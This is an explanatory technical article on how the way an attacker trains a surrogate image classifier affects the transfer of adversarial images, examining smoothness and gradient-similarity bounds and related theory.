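# Do smoothness and gradient similarity explain how surrogate training affects adversarial transfer?

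## Transfer attacks and the claim about smoothness and gradient similarity

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, puts it in the wrong class. The change can be too small for a person to notice. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can compute which pixel changes are most effective at causing this error. In a transfer attack, the attacker does not have the weights of the classifier under attack (the target), so they train or download a substitute (the surrogate), craft adversarial images on it, and try them on the target. The transfer success rate is the share of these images that the target misclassifies.

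The success rate of a transfer attack depends heavily on how the attacker trained the surrogate. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) changed only the surrogate's training recipe, and the success rate against the same target ranged from about 20% to above 98%. They attribute such differences to how smooth the surrogate's loss is around an image and how closely the surrogate's gradients align with the target's. Several common recipes improve one of these properties but worsen the other.

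### How the attack works

A classifier's loss measures how badly its output fits the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. To choose those changes, the attacker uses the input gradient, which contains one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

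The attacker also needs a limit, since anyone can fool a classifier by swapping the picture for another one. This limit is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a surrogate $F$ with loss $\ell_F$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ \ell_F(x+\delta,\, y).$$

Image experiments usually limit the change to each pixel value separately. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 levels.

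Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for $\delta$:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the surrogate's input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid pixel range, then return to step 2.

The attacker stops after a set number of rounds and keeps the result. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class in advance and lowers the loss for that class instead.

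None of these steps involves the target, so it needs explaining why the target falls for the result. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, gave a short derivation. Over a small enough distance a loss behaves like a straight slope, and a change $\delta$ raises the target's loss by $\delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G$, where $G$ is the target. Suppose the budget limits the ordinary Euclidean length of $\delta$. An attacker with full access to the target would step along the target's own gradient and gain $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G\|$. An attacker who has only the surrogate steps along the surrogate's gradient and gains

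$$\Delta \ell_G = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The transfer attack therefore achieves a fraction $\cos\theta$ of what full access would have achieved.

This fraction can be low even in attacks that succeed. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.141, or an angle of about 82 degrees, between two ordinarily trained networks of different design. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values would typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so the alignment is weak but well above chance. Attacks between these two designs still succeeded 71.4% of the time at a budget of 8/255. Part of the reason is that the loss of a deep network is steep. If an attacker with full access could succeed with a tiny change, a fraction of that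 efficiency is enough to succeed within a larger budget.

### The two quantities

Gradient similarity is the cosine from the derivation above, taken at one image and then averaged over many:

$$S(F,G;x,y)=\frac{\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\|\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)\|}.$$

It equals 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

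Local smoothness concerns the surrogate alone. The Hessian of the loss, $\nabla_x^2 \ell_F$, is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels, and it describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. Zhang and colleagues take its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and average it over images:

$$\sigma_F=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2 \ell_F(x,y)\big)\big].$$

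A small $\sigma_F$ means a smooth surrogate, so an "improvement in smoothness" is a fall in this number.

The difference between gradient similarity and smoothness is easier to see for an image with only two pixels. Every possible image is then a point on a plane, and the loss is the height of a surface above that point. The surrogate and the target have different surfaces. The attacker starts at the original image, must stay within a small square around it, and tries to gain height on the target's surface while seeing only the surrogate's. Gradient similarity measures how closely the uphill directions on the two surfaces agree at the starting point. If they are 60 degrees apart, the first step gains half the height it could have gained. Smoothness measures how far that first direction stays useful. If the surrogate's surface is smooth, the attacker can keep going the same way to the edge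 of the square. On a rugged surface, the path soon bends towards a small nearby bump and stops at the top, and the target's surface probably has no bump there. Demontis and colleagues illustrate their argument with a similar sketch, in which an attack on an irregular surrogate ends on a narrow peak and then fails even against the same type of classifier trained on other data.

The effect of smoothness also seems to depend on the perturbation budget. When the budget is very small, the surrogate's gradient has no room to change direction along the attack path, so only its initial direction matters. As the budget grows, a lack of smoothness in the surrogate hurts transfer more.

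An attacker can measure a surrogate's smoothness without access to the target, but measuring gradient similarity requires the target's gradients, which a transfer attacker by definition does not have. Gradient similarity is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for carrying out attacks.

The smoothness measure has a weakness that will matter for some recipes. How much the path bends depends on the curvature relative to the length of the gradient, but the measure uses only the largest eigenvalue. If a recipe merely halves the whole loss around an image, that eigenvalue halves too, and the surrogate counts as smoother even though the direction of its gradient is unchanged.

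### Where the idea came from

Demontis and colleagues had already linked transfer to both gradient alignment and a property related to smoothness, and in their experiments the two affected transfer in the same direction. They trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines, using 5,900 images for each target and a separate 5,900 for each surrogate, and repeated everything ten times. For each of several learning algorithms, they made a complex version and a simple version, mostly by changing the strength of regularization, which limits a model's complexity during training. Attacks made on the simple surrogates transferred better on average, even when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of their data.

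They measured stability by loss variability, which is how much the surrogate's loss at a given image changes when the surrogate is retrained on a fresh sample of data. Simple models had lower loss variability, and their gradients were also better aligned with those of the targets. The practical advice was to use strongly regularized surrogates. The neural networks in the digit experiments had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, which is tiny by the standards of image recognition, so it was unclear whether the advice would apply to deep networks.

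Loss variability is the variance of the loss across repeated trainings, while local smoothness concerns the curvature of the loss in one trained model. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two are connected because a smoother loss has fewer and wider peaks within the budget, and so varies less. Their argument is plausible but informal.

The same 2018 paper contains an early sign that alignment and stability do not always go together. In poisoning attacks, where the attacker corrupts the target's training data instead of its inputs, the best surrogates generally had the same level of regularization as the target, and good alignment mattered more than low variability.

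*TRS* (2021), by Zhuolin Yang and colleagues, is a defence method that trains an ensemble, a group of models that classify jointly, so that an attack on one member does not transfer to the rest. It adds a penalty for each pair of members to the usual classification loss. The penalty is designed to make the members' gradients differ and their losses smooth. Yang and colleagues also proved bounds on transfer in terms of smoothness and gradient similarity. Zhang and colleagues adapted the lower bound to the attacker's goal of increasing transfer from a surrogate, and replaced its global measure of smoothness with the local one defined above.

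### A little robustness helps, a lot does not

The observation that Zhang and colleagues set out to explain concerns adversarial training. This is a defence: at every training step the developer perturbs the training images to raise the model's own loss, and then trains the model to classify the perturbed images correctly. Formally, the developer minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

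over the weights of the model $f$, and the $\epsilon$ in this formula is the strength of the training.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon reported in 2021 that models adversarially trained with very small perturbations are better surrogates than ordinary models. Zhang and colleagues found the same. In their tests, the attack success rate against one CIFAR-10 target rose from 79.9% to 87.8%, but the advantage disappeared when the adversarial training was strong.

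Weak adversarial training of the surrogate improves transfer, but past some point stronger training reduces it. Two explanations are plausible, but each accounts for only one of these effects. Robust models might have learned something general about images that other models share, but then stronger training should improve transfer further. Or they might have become too unlike ordinary models to be useful stand-ins, but then any adversarial training should reduce transfer. The earlier advice to regularize heavily does not resolve this either, because stronger adversarial training keeps making the surrogate smoother even after the transfer success rate starts to fall.

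Zhang and colleagues propose that smoothness and gradient similarity change at different rates. Smoothness improves very quickly at low strengths, then levels off because the surrogate is already about as smooth as it will get. Gradient similarity declines slowly and keeps declining. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity at first, but only the loss continues after smoothness levels off.

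Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) can derive the gain in smoothness from the training objective, under a simplifying assumption. To explain the decline in similarity, they propose the distribution-shift hypothesis, which says that a surrogate trained on altered images or labels has gradients less similar to those of a target trained on the original data. Adversarial training alters the images, and stronger training alters them more. They reason that natural photographs occupy a thin region of the space of possible pixel patterns, that many perturbed images lie outside it, and that a model fitted to such images learns gradients that a model of ordinary photographs does not share. In the slides for their conference talk, they call the hypothesis intuitive and concede that the decline "cannot be well-explained theoretically", so the hypothesis has to be judged by experiments.

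### What the account must predict

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity is "strongly correlated" with transfer, as long as the surrogate is accurate and the attack on it is effective. It is more useful to test a stronger version of this claim, that under the same conditions a training recipe affects transfer only through these two quantities.

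The account risks merely redescribing the results. For small budgets, the derivation by Demontis and colleagues makes the cosine equal to the relative success of the attack by algebra, when success means the increase in the target's loss. A correlation between gradient similarity and transfer is then to be expected. The proposed trade-off can also fit either outcome. If a recipe raises transfer, one can say that the effect of smoothness outweighed that of similarity, and if it lowers transfer, one can say the reverse. Unless the weights of the two effects are fixed beforehand, no result could count against the trade-off.

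The account earns its keep if it leads to expectations that could turn out wrong:

- Two surrogates with the same smoothness and the same similarity to a target should transfer equally well to it, whatever recipes produced them.
- A recipe that improves one quantity and leaves the other alone should raise transfer. Combining a recipe that is good for smoothness with one that is good for similarity should beat both.
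- Similarity should matter most at small perturbation budgets, and smoothness should gain weight as the budget grows.
- Recipes that alter the images or labels should lower gradient similarity, and more so at higher strength.

The last of these is part of the distribution-shift hypothesis, which could be false even if the rest of the account is true. Smoothness and gradient similarity might still determine transfer if similarity falls for a reason other than distribution shift.

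The main opposing view is that no such simple account exists. According to Zhang and colleagues, Mao and colleagues (2022) concluded from a large study of attacks on commercial image services that surrogates' properties interact chaotically and that an attacker can find a good surrogate only by trial and error.

### The central experiment

Most of the controlled evidence comes from one experimental setup, which Zhang and colleagues ran on two image datasets. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet18 surrogate from scratch for 200 passes through the data. For ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 224×224-pixel images, they took a larger ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for 50 passes. Each dataset has four target models with other architectures, which by default had standard training on unaltered data.

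They compared standard training with nine recipes: adversarial training, mixup, CutMix, Cutout, label smoothing, three kinds of gradient penalty, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). They trained each recipe at five or more strengths and repeated every setting with three random seeds. For the gradient penalties and SAM, they kept only strengths at which the surrogate stayed above 90% accuracy, so that low accuracy alone would not explain poor transfer.

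They then attacked each surrogate with PGD at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and repeated the comparison with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. The paper gives no step count for the PGD transfer attack. The attack budgets limit the change to each pixel value, while the strength of adversarial training limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a training strength of 1 cannot be compared directly with an attack budget of 8/255.

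Standard training produced the following average success rates, which are the baselines for every recipe.

| Collection | Target | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 54.3% | 79.9% | 92.8% | 39.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 42.3% | 71.4% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | InceptionV3 | 53.6% | 80.1% | 93.3% | 43.6% |
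| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 70.7% | 93.0% | 98.6% | 68.8% |
| ImageNette | VGG16 | 11.2% | 28.7% | 61.7% | 10.4% |
| ImageNette | DenseNet121 | 17.5% | 42.7% | 81.4% | 19.6% |
| ImageNette | MobileNetV2 | 7.6% | 18.3% | 49.3% | 4.2% |
| ImageNette | Xception | 8.7% | 18.5% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Some of these baselines leave little room for improvement. Against DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, a perfect surrogate could add only 1.4 percentage points. The smaller budgets, the targeted attacks and the ImageNette results are more informative. The untargeted CIFAR-10 baselines at 8/255 also have error margins of 1.2 to 3.5 points over the three seeds, so a difference of two or three points between recipes means little.

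Comparisons between CIFAR-10 and ImageNette need more caution than comparisons within either dataset, because the images, the surrogate's architecture and the training procedure all differ. When a recipe works on CIFAR-10 and fails on ImageNette, the cause could be the images, the larger network, or the ImageNette surrogates' pretraining on unaltered ImageNet images.

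## Theory: the bounds that link the two quantities to transfer

Zhang and colleagues base their account on a theorem that gives a lower bound on the probability of a successful transfer attack. The bound rises when the surrogate is smoother or its gradients are more similar to the target's. In realistic conditions, however, the bound is below zero, so it does not constrain the probability. The theorem is a reason to measure these two quantities, but it does not prove that they determine transfer.

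*TRS* also contains an upper bound on transfer, which is lower for smoother models. Whether smoothness helps an attacker therefore depends on how similar the gradients are. Later theoretical work disputes the related belief that adversarial images transfer better when the surrogate's loss is flat around them.

### The lower bound, step by step

The theorem counts an attack as a successful transfer only if the surrogate $F$ and the target $G$ both classify the original image $x$ correctly and both misclassify the altered image $x+\delta$. This is slightly stricter than the transfer success rate, which depends only on the target. The surrogate and the target misclassify original images with probabilities $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$, and the attack fails to fool the surrogate with probability at most $\alpha$. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$, though Zhang and colleagues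 note that the result extends to limits on the change to each pixel value.

The proof begins by adding up the ways to fail. The probability that at least one of the four events does not happen is at most the sum of the four separate probabilities, so

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \ge\ 1-\gamma_F-\gamma_G-\alpha-\Pr\big(G(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Only the last term is unknown. It is the probability that the target still classifies the altered image correctly.

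The target does so when its loss for the correct class is lower than its loss for every other class. A Taylor expansion relates the loss at the altered image to the loss and gradient at the original one:

$$\ell_G(x+\delta,y)=\ell_G(x,y)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)+r,\qquad |r|\le \tfrac12\,\bar\sigma_G\,\epsilon^2.$$

The remainder $r$ is the effect of curvature. Here $\bar\sigma_G$ is the largest curvature at any image in the data, whereas Zhang and colleagues measure smoothness in their experiments as an average over images.

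It helps to divide the middle term by the length of the gradient. The result is the distance that the attack moves the image in the direction in which the model's loss initially rises fastest. Call this distance the attack's progress on that model. It lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Rearranging the expansion gives an amount of progress that is enough to fool the target on any image:

$$c_G=\max_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\ne y}\ell_G(x+\delta,y')-\ell_G(x,y)+\bar\sigma_G\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)\|}.$$

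The numerator is the rise in loss that the attack needs, plus an allowance for curvature that works against the attack. Dividing the numerator by the slope gives a distance.

The same expansion for the surrogate gives a minimum instead. If the attack fooled the surrogate, its progress on the surrogate was at least

$$c_F=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\ne y}\ell_F(x+\delta,y')-\ell_F(x,y)-\bar\sigma_F\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y)\|}.$$

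The curvature term is negative here because curvature may have contributed to the attack's success. This is the only place where the surrogate's smoothness enters the theorem. An attack on a smooth surrogate can succeed only by moving far along the initial gradient, while an attack on a sharply curved surrogate can succeed by following bends in the loss that have little to do with that gradient. Success on a sharply curved surrogate is therefore weaker evidence about the direction of $\delta$.

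The next step converts progress on the surrogate into progress on the target. Two arrows of length 1 whose directions have cosine $S$ have their tips $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart. A change of length $\epsilon$ therefore cannot make more than $\epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$ less progress along one arrow than along the other. Zhang and colleagues apply this with $\underline{S}$, the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients at any image. Whenever the attack fools the surrogate, its progress on the target is at least

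$$c_F-\epsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}.$$

This guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and otherwise the progress could be as low as $-\epsilon$. Together, the two cases give a minimum for the average progress on the target. Markov's inequality then limits how often the progress can fall short of $c_G$. Putting that limit into the first inequality gives

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)-(\gamma_F+\gamma_G)-\frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)-c_F(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_G}-\frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon-c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}.$$

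The original version of this inequality, in *TRS*, measures smoothness by a constant $\beta$, the highest rate at which the gradient changes between any two possible images. Zhang and colleagues' $\bar\sigma$ is never larger than $\beta$, so it gives a tighter bound.

Zhang and colleagues argue that $c_G$ is small because the target's curvature is small compared with the budget and its gradient is relatively large. The bound then has the form $C-k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$, with $C$ and $k$ positive, so it rises with gradient similarity. A smoother surrogate has a larger $c_F$, which also raises the bound.

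### Putting numbers into the lower bound

The following check is not from either paper and uses only the inequality above.

Start with the best case an attacker could hope for, in which the surrogate is an exact copy of the target. Suppose that the model makes no errors on original images and that the attack always fools it. The true probability of transfer is then 100%. With $\alpha=\gamma_F=\gamma_G=0$ and $\underline{S}=1$, the bound becomes

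$$\frac{c_F-c_G}{\epsilon-c_G}.$$

For a single model, the least progress that a successful attack must have made cannot exceed the most that any attack could need. So $c_F$ is at most $c_G$, and the bound is at most zero. (The last step of the proof works only if $c_G$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, so the denominator is positive.)

For two different models, still with a perfect attack and no errors on original images, the bound is positive only if

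$$c_F-c_G>\epsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}.$$

An attack's progress cannot exceed its budget, so $c_F$ is at most $\epsilon$. In practice $c_G$ is at least zero, because it could be negative only if, on every image, the attack left the target more confident in a wrong class than it had been in the correct class. One image on which the attack fails rules this out, if the target originally gave the correct class a probability above one half. The left side of the inequality is then at most $\epsilon$, so the square root must be below 1 and $\underline{S}$ must exceed 0.5.

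This threshold rises quickly as the attack fails more often on the surrogate. At a 10% failure rate, $\underline{S}$ must exceed about 0.70. At a failure rate of one third, the bound cannot be positive at any similarity.

Real surrogates are far from these values. The two ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks in the earlier example have an average cosine of 0.141, so $\underline{S}$, the minimum over images, is at most 0.141. Even with $\underline{S}=0.141$ and every other term at its most favourable value, the bound is $1-1.31=-0.31$, although most attacks between these designs succeed at a budget of 8/255.

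A negative bound is not evidence against the account, because much of the bound's looseness comes from the proof. In the derivation by Demontis and colleagues, an attack that takes a single step along the surrogate's gradient makes progress of exactly $\epsilon\cos\theta$ on the target. At a cosine of 0.141, that progress is $0.141\epsilon$, but the argument about the two arrows gives a lower bound of only $-0.31\epsilon$. The requirement of a cosine above 0.5 therefore comes from the proof technique.

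The surrogate's curvature also does not affect the single-step attack, because $\delta$ depends only on the gradient at the original image. If smoothness helps by keeping an attack close to its initial direction, it should help multi-step attacks such as PGD but not single-step attacks. Smoother surrogates could still do better in single-step attacks if the same training also improved their gradient similarity. Comparing the two kinds of attack on the same surrogates would therefore directly test the proposed mechanism.

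A lower bound that is always negative also cannot show how much either quantity matters. If smoother training raises the bound from $-0.5$ to $-0.3$, the true success rate can still rise, fall or stay the same. Measuring the relative importance of smoothness and similarity therefore requires experiments.

### Curvature at the image and along the attack path

The remainder in the Taylor expansion depends on the loss's curvature at some point between the original image and the altered one. The constant $\beta$ in *TRS* covers every possible image, including those points. Zhang and colleagues define $\bar\sigma$ only at images in the data, so it does not cover the points in between, where the loss may curve much more sharply than at the original image.

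A model with a single score shows how much this can matter. Let $w$ be a fixed direction of length 1, and let the model assign an image to the first class if the score $w\cdot x$ is positive and to the second if it is negative. For an image of the first class, use the standard logistic loss

$$\ell(x)=\log\big(1+e^{-k\,w\cdot x}\big),$$

where $k$ controls the model's confidence. Take an image with a score of 2 and an attack that moves it 3 units against $w$. The new score is $-1$, and the attack succeeds.

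With $k=3$, the curvature at the original image is 0.022. The attack crosses the boundary between the classes, where the curvature is 2.25, about a hundred times higher. If the expansion used the curvature at the original image, it would limit the loss after the attack to 0.12, but the actual loss is 3.05.

Defining $\bar\sigma$ as the largest curvature anywhere within the budget around the data can repair the theorem, but Zhang and colleagues measure the average curvature at unaltered images. The difference probably also matters for deep networks. When a network fits an image almost perfectly, its loss is often nearly flat there and much more curved near the boundary with another class, where a successful attack goes, so a surrogate that is smooth by their measurements could still be highly curved along the attack path.

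The same model gives reason to doubt that $c_G$ is small. A classifier that fits an image well has a loss close to zero there and usually a short gradient. The length of that gradient is in the denominator of $c_G$, so a short gradient can make $c_G$ large. If the surrogate and target are identical, with $k=1$, and every image has a score of 2 for its correct class, the attack above always succeeds and transfers. But $c_G$ is then about 5.5, which exceeds the budget of 3, so the proof does not apply.

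### Three surrogates that transfer identically

Changing $k$ in this model exposes a problem with curvature as a measure of a surrogate's quality. The loss rises fastest in the direction $-w$, whatever the value of $k$. An attack that uses only the direction of the gradient, or only the signs of its entries as PGD does, therefore produces the same altered images for every $k$. These images fool any given target equally often. The surrogates also have the same accuracy and the same gradient similarity to every target. Their curvatures nevertheless differ by a factor of almost five:

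| $k$ | Curvature at the original image | Length of gradient at the original image | Curvature divided by gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.134 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 2.99 |

By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the surrogate with $k=3$ is the smoothest and the one with $k=1$ is the least smooth. Their account implies that when two surrogates have equal gradient similarity, the smoother one should transfer better, but here it does not.

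Curvature divided by the length of the gradient does not predict transfer either. It ranks $k=3$ last instead of first, but the three surrogates transfer equally well. All the curvature in this model lies along the gradient, so moving along the gradient changes only its length. An attack path bends only if the gradient changes direction, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian does not distinguish a change in direction from a change in length.

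The example extends beyond linear models. In a two-class network of any depth, multiplying the difference between the two class scores by a constant changes the curvature of the loss but not the direction of any gradient. With more than two classes, the direction changes somewhat, because the gradient combines a term for each wrong class and rescaling changes their relative weights.

Curvature may still predict transfer among real surrogates if the training recipes that lower it also reduce changes in the gradient's direction. But a recipe that mainly changes the network's confidence can raise or lower measured curvature without affecting transfer, so a measured gain in smoothness needs checking against changes in confidence.

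### The upper bound, where smoothness hurts the attacker

Since *TRS* is a defence, Yang and colleagues also needed to know what keeps transfer low. Their upper bound applies when both models have gradients no longer than $B$ and a smoothness constant of at most $\beta$ over all possible images:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ \le\ \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2}.$$

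Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on original images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model has for any wrong class on an original image, and $\bar S$ is the highest cosine similarity between their gradients anywhere. The formula holds only if the denominator is positive.

The idea behind the bound is that a single change to an image cannot align fully with two gradients that point in different directions. The best compromise lies halfway between them. If the gradients are perpendicular, the compromise is 45 degrees from each, so on at least one of the models the attack makes at most 71% of the progress its budget allows. It then fails on that model unless the model's loss on the original image was already high, which is rare when the average losses are low.

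Roughness increases $\beta\epsilon^2$, which shrinks the denominator and raises the upper bound on transfer, so the upper bound is lower for smoother models. In the lower bound, smoothness had the opposite effect and raised the guaranteed minimum. The two results are compatible because gradients that are similar or dissimilar at the original image tend to stay that way throughout the perturbation budget when the models are smooth. Yang and colleagues show that without smoothness, two jagged class boundaries can run arbitrarily close together while being perpendicular almost everywhere. An attack that crosses one boundary will then usually cross the other too, despite the low gradient similarity.

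On this reading, smoothness strengthens the effect of gradient similarity rather than simply adding a fixed amount of transfer. Yang and colleagues describe this as a stronger correlation between similarity and transfer in smooth models. The formulas support this only in the sense that smoothness brings the two bounds closer together, which leaves less room for factors other than similarity to determine transfer. A given increase in similarity actually moves each bound less when the models are smoother. An analysis that gives smoothness and similarity separate fixed effects would miss such an interaction.

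The upper bound requires the target to be smooth as well as the surrogate, so smoothing the surrogate alone does not guarantee that the bound applies. The bound also covers only a narrow range of budgets, as a short calculation shows (again not from the paper). An attack can change either model's loss for any class by at most $\epsilon B$. To fool a model on an image that it fits perfectly, the attack has to raise the loss for the correct class from zero and lower the loss for a wrong class from at least $\ell_{\min}$ until they meet. This is possible only if $2\epsilon B$ is at least $\ell_{\min}$. At smaller budgets, no attack works on such images, so none can transfer. For perpendicular gradients, the upper bound stops applying when $1.71\epsilon B$ reaches $\ell_{\min}$, or at a smaller budget if there is any curvature. When each model can be attacked individually, the bound therefore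 limits transfer only for budgets up to 17% above the smallest workable one.

On real data, $\ell_{\min}$ can also be tiny. If either model gives a wrong class 99% probability on just one original image, $\ell_{\min}$ is at most 0.01. Like the lower bound, the upper bound is more useful qualitatively than numerically.

An experiment in *TRS* supports the view that low gradient similarity is not enough. Yang and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 ensembles and attacked each using PGD with full access to the ensemble and a budget of 0.01 per pixel value. The ensemble trained only with a penalty on gradient similarity classified 0.0% of the attacked images correctly. Adding a penalty on large gradients at the training images raised this to 15.7%. Replacing that added penalty with one on the largest gradients they could find near each image raised it to 50.5%.

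The gap between the last two results suggests that smoothness around an image matters more than smoothness at the image, which fits the problem of where to measure curvature. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about transfer, because short gradients also make each member harder to fool on its own, and the attack targeted the whole ensemble rather than transferring from one member to another.

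Yang and colleagues also have a result about transfer that involves neither quantity. For two-class models, they consider attacks that barely change the distribution of images. The measure is the total variation distance $\rho$, the largest difference in probability that the original and altered images assign to any set of pictures. If both models have an error rate of at most $\eta$ and the attack fails on the surrogate with probability at most $\alpha$, it fools the target with probability at least

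$$1-\alpha-2\eta-\rho.$$

This bound, which would explain transfer by the models' accuracy alone, is also empty. The set of all images that the surrogate misclassifies contains at most a share $\eta$ of the original images and at least $1-\alpha$ of the altered ones, assuming that the alterations leave each image's true class unchanged. So $\rho$ is at least $1-\alpha-\eta$, and the guaranteed probability is at most $-\eta$.

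Attackers have nevertheless used the theory in *TRS* to justify making surrogates smoother. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) describes the link to the lower bound as the intuition behind several methods that fine-tune a surrogate for smoothness. The lower bound cannot justify these methods, though they may work well in practice.

### Flatness around the adversarial image

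Other work studies how flat the loss is around the altered image that an attack produces. The attacker leaves the surrogate unchanged and searches for an altered image around which the surrogate's loss stays high in every direction, hoping that a broad region of high loss is more likely than a narrow peak to overlap with a high-loss region of the target. This flatness is a property of the altered image, whereas Zhang and colleagues' smoothness is a property of the surrogate at original images, so a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

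Practical evidence that flat adversarial images transfer better came before the theory. Ge, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, found that seeking such images improved transfer, but acknowledged that the link lacked theoretical analysis. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) also reports better attacks and an underexplored theoretical basis.

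Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, argued that greater flatness does not guarantee better transfer. They study the gap between the target's and the surrogate's loss, $D=\ell_G-\ell_F$. An adversarial image transfers well if the surrogate's loss on it is high and the gap is small. For small changes $\delta$, they bound the average squared gap at the altered image by the sum of three terms:

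$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[D(x+\delta)^2\big]\ \le\ &\ \mathbb{E}\big[D(x)^2+C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big]\\ &+(1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla\log F(x+\delta)\|^2\big]\\ &+2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|^2\sum_i\big|\partial_i^2\log F(x+\delta)\big|\Big].\end{aligned}$$

Here, $\log F$ is the log of the surrogate's probability for the correct class, and $C$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the distribution of images. The first line measures how much the models differ at the original image. The other two measure slope and curvature at the altered image, so they shrink when the surrogate is flat there.

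To derive this, Fan and colleagues assume that the surrogate consists of linear layers with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. They also assume that the density of natural images is bounded and changes at a bounded rate, and that altered images are less probable than the originals. Finally, they assume that the surrogate's loss on an adversarial image is at least as high as the target's, which is plausible because the attacker optimized the image against the surrogate.

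They conclude that flatness alone does not determine the bound, since the models may still differ at the original image. This is correct, but it does not show that flat images can fail to transfer better, because the true gap may be well below the upper bound. A counterexample from the model with a single score does show this. At the altered image with score $-1$, the gradient's length is 0.31 for $k=0.5$ and 2.86 for $k=3$. By this measure, the surrogate with $k=0.5$ is about nine times flatter there, but the altered image is the same in both cases and transfers equally well.

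Their bound also has more in common with Zhang and colleagues' account than its conclusion suggests. Writing out the squared gradient of the gap gives

$$\|\nabla D\|^2=\|\nabla\ell_G\|^2+\|\nabla\ell_F\|^2-2\,\|\nabla\ell_G\|\,\|\nabla\ell_F\|\cos\theta,$$

so gradient similarity at the original image is part of the first line. For gradients of given lengths, a higher cosine lowers the bound. Both theories thus combine a measure of agreement between the models with a measure of how the surrogate's loss behaves nearby.

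They differ about how much similarity matters in practice. Fan and colleagues expect the first line to be modest because both models have a low loss on original images, and they reason that models with similar losses also have similar gradients. They infer that a surrogate mainly needs to match the target's predictions, not its architecture or training data. But two models that fit an image well may have short gradients that point in unrelated directions. The difference $\nabla D$ is then small even though the cosine is near zero. The direction still matters because an attack such as PGD moves a fixed distance at each step, no matter how short the gradient is.

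The theorem has a second part, which is meant to turn the limit on the gap into a guarantee about the target's loss. With $K$ for the sum of the three terms, it reads

$$\|\ell_G(x+\delta)\|^2\ \ge\ \big|\,\|\ell_F(x+\delta)\|^2-K\,\big|.$$

As printed, the inequality cannot hold in general. Once $K$ is large, it would guarantee a higher target loss the more the models differ. If the surrogate's loss is 2, the target's is 1 and $K$ is 100, it requires $1 \geq 96$. The first part does imply that the target's root-mean-square loss is at least the surrogate's minus $\sqrt{K}$, but this bound is informative only when the attack raises the surrogate's loss above $\sqrt{K}$.

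Fan and colleagues also used the theory to build an attack, TPA, which optimizes a stand-in that takes less computation than the bound itself. They report that TPA was the first transfer attack to reach an average success rate of 90% against transformers, which differ considerably from the convolutional networks in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments. This result is evidence that the attack works, but not that the bound explains its success.

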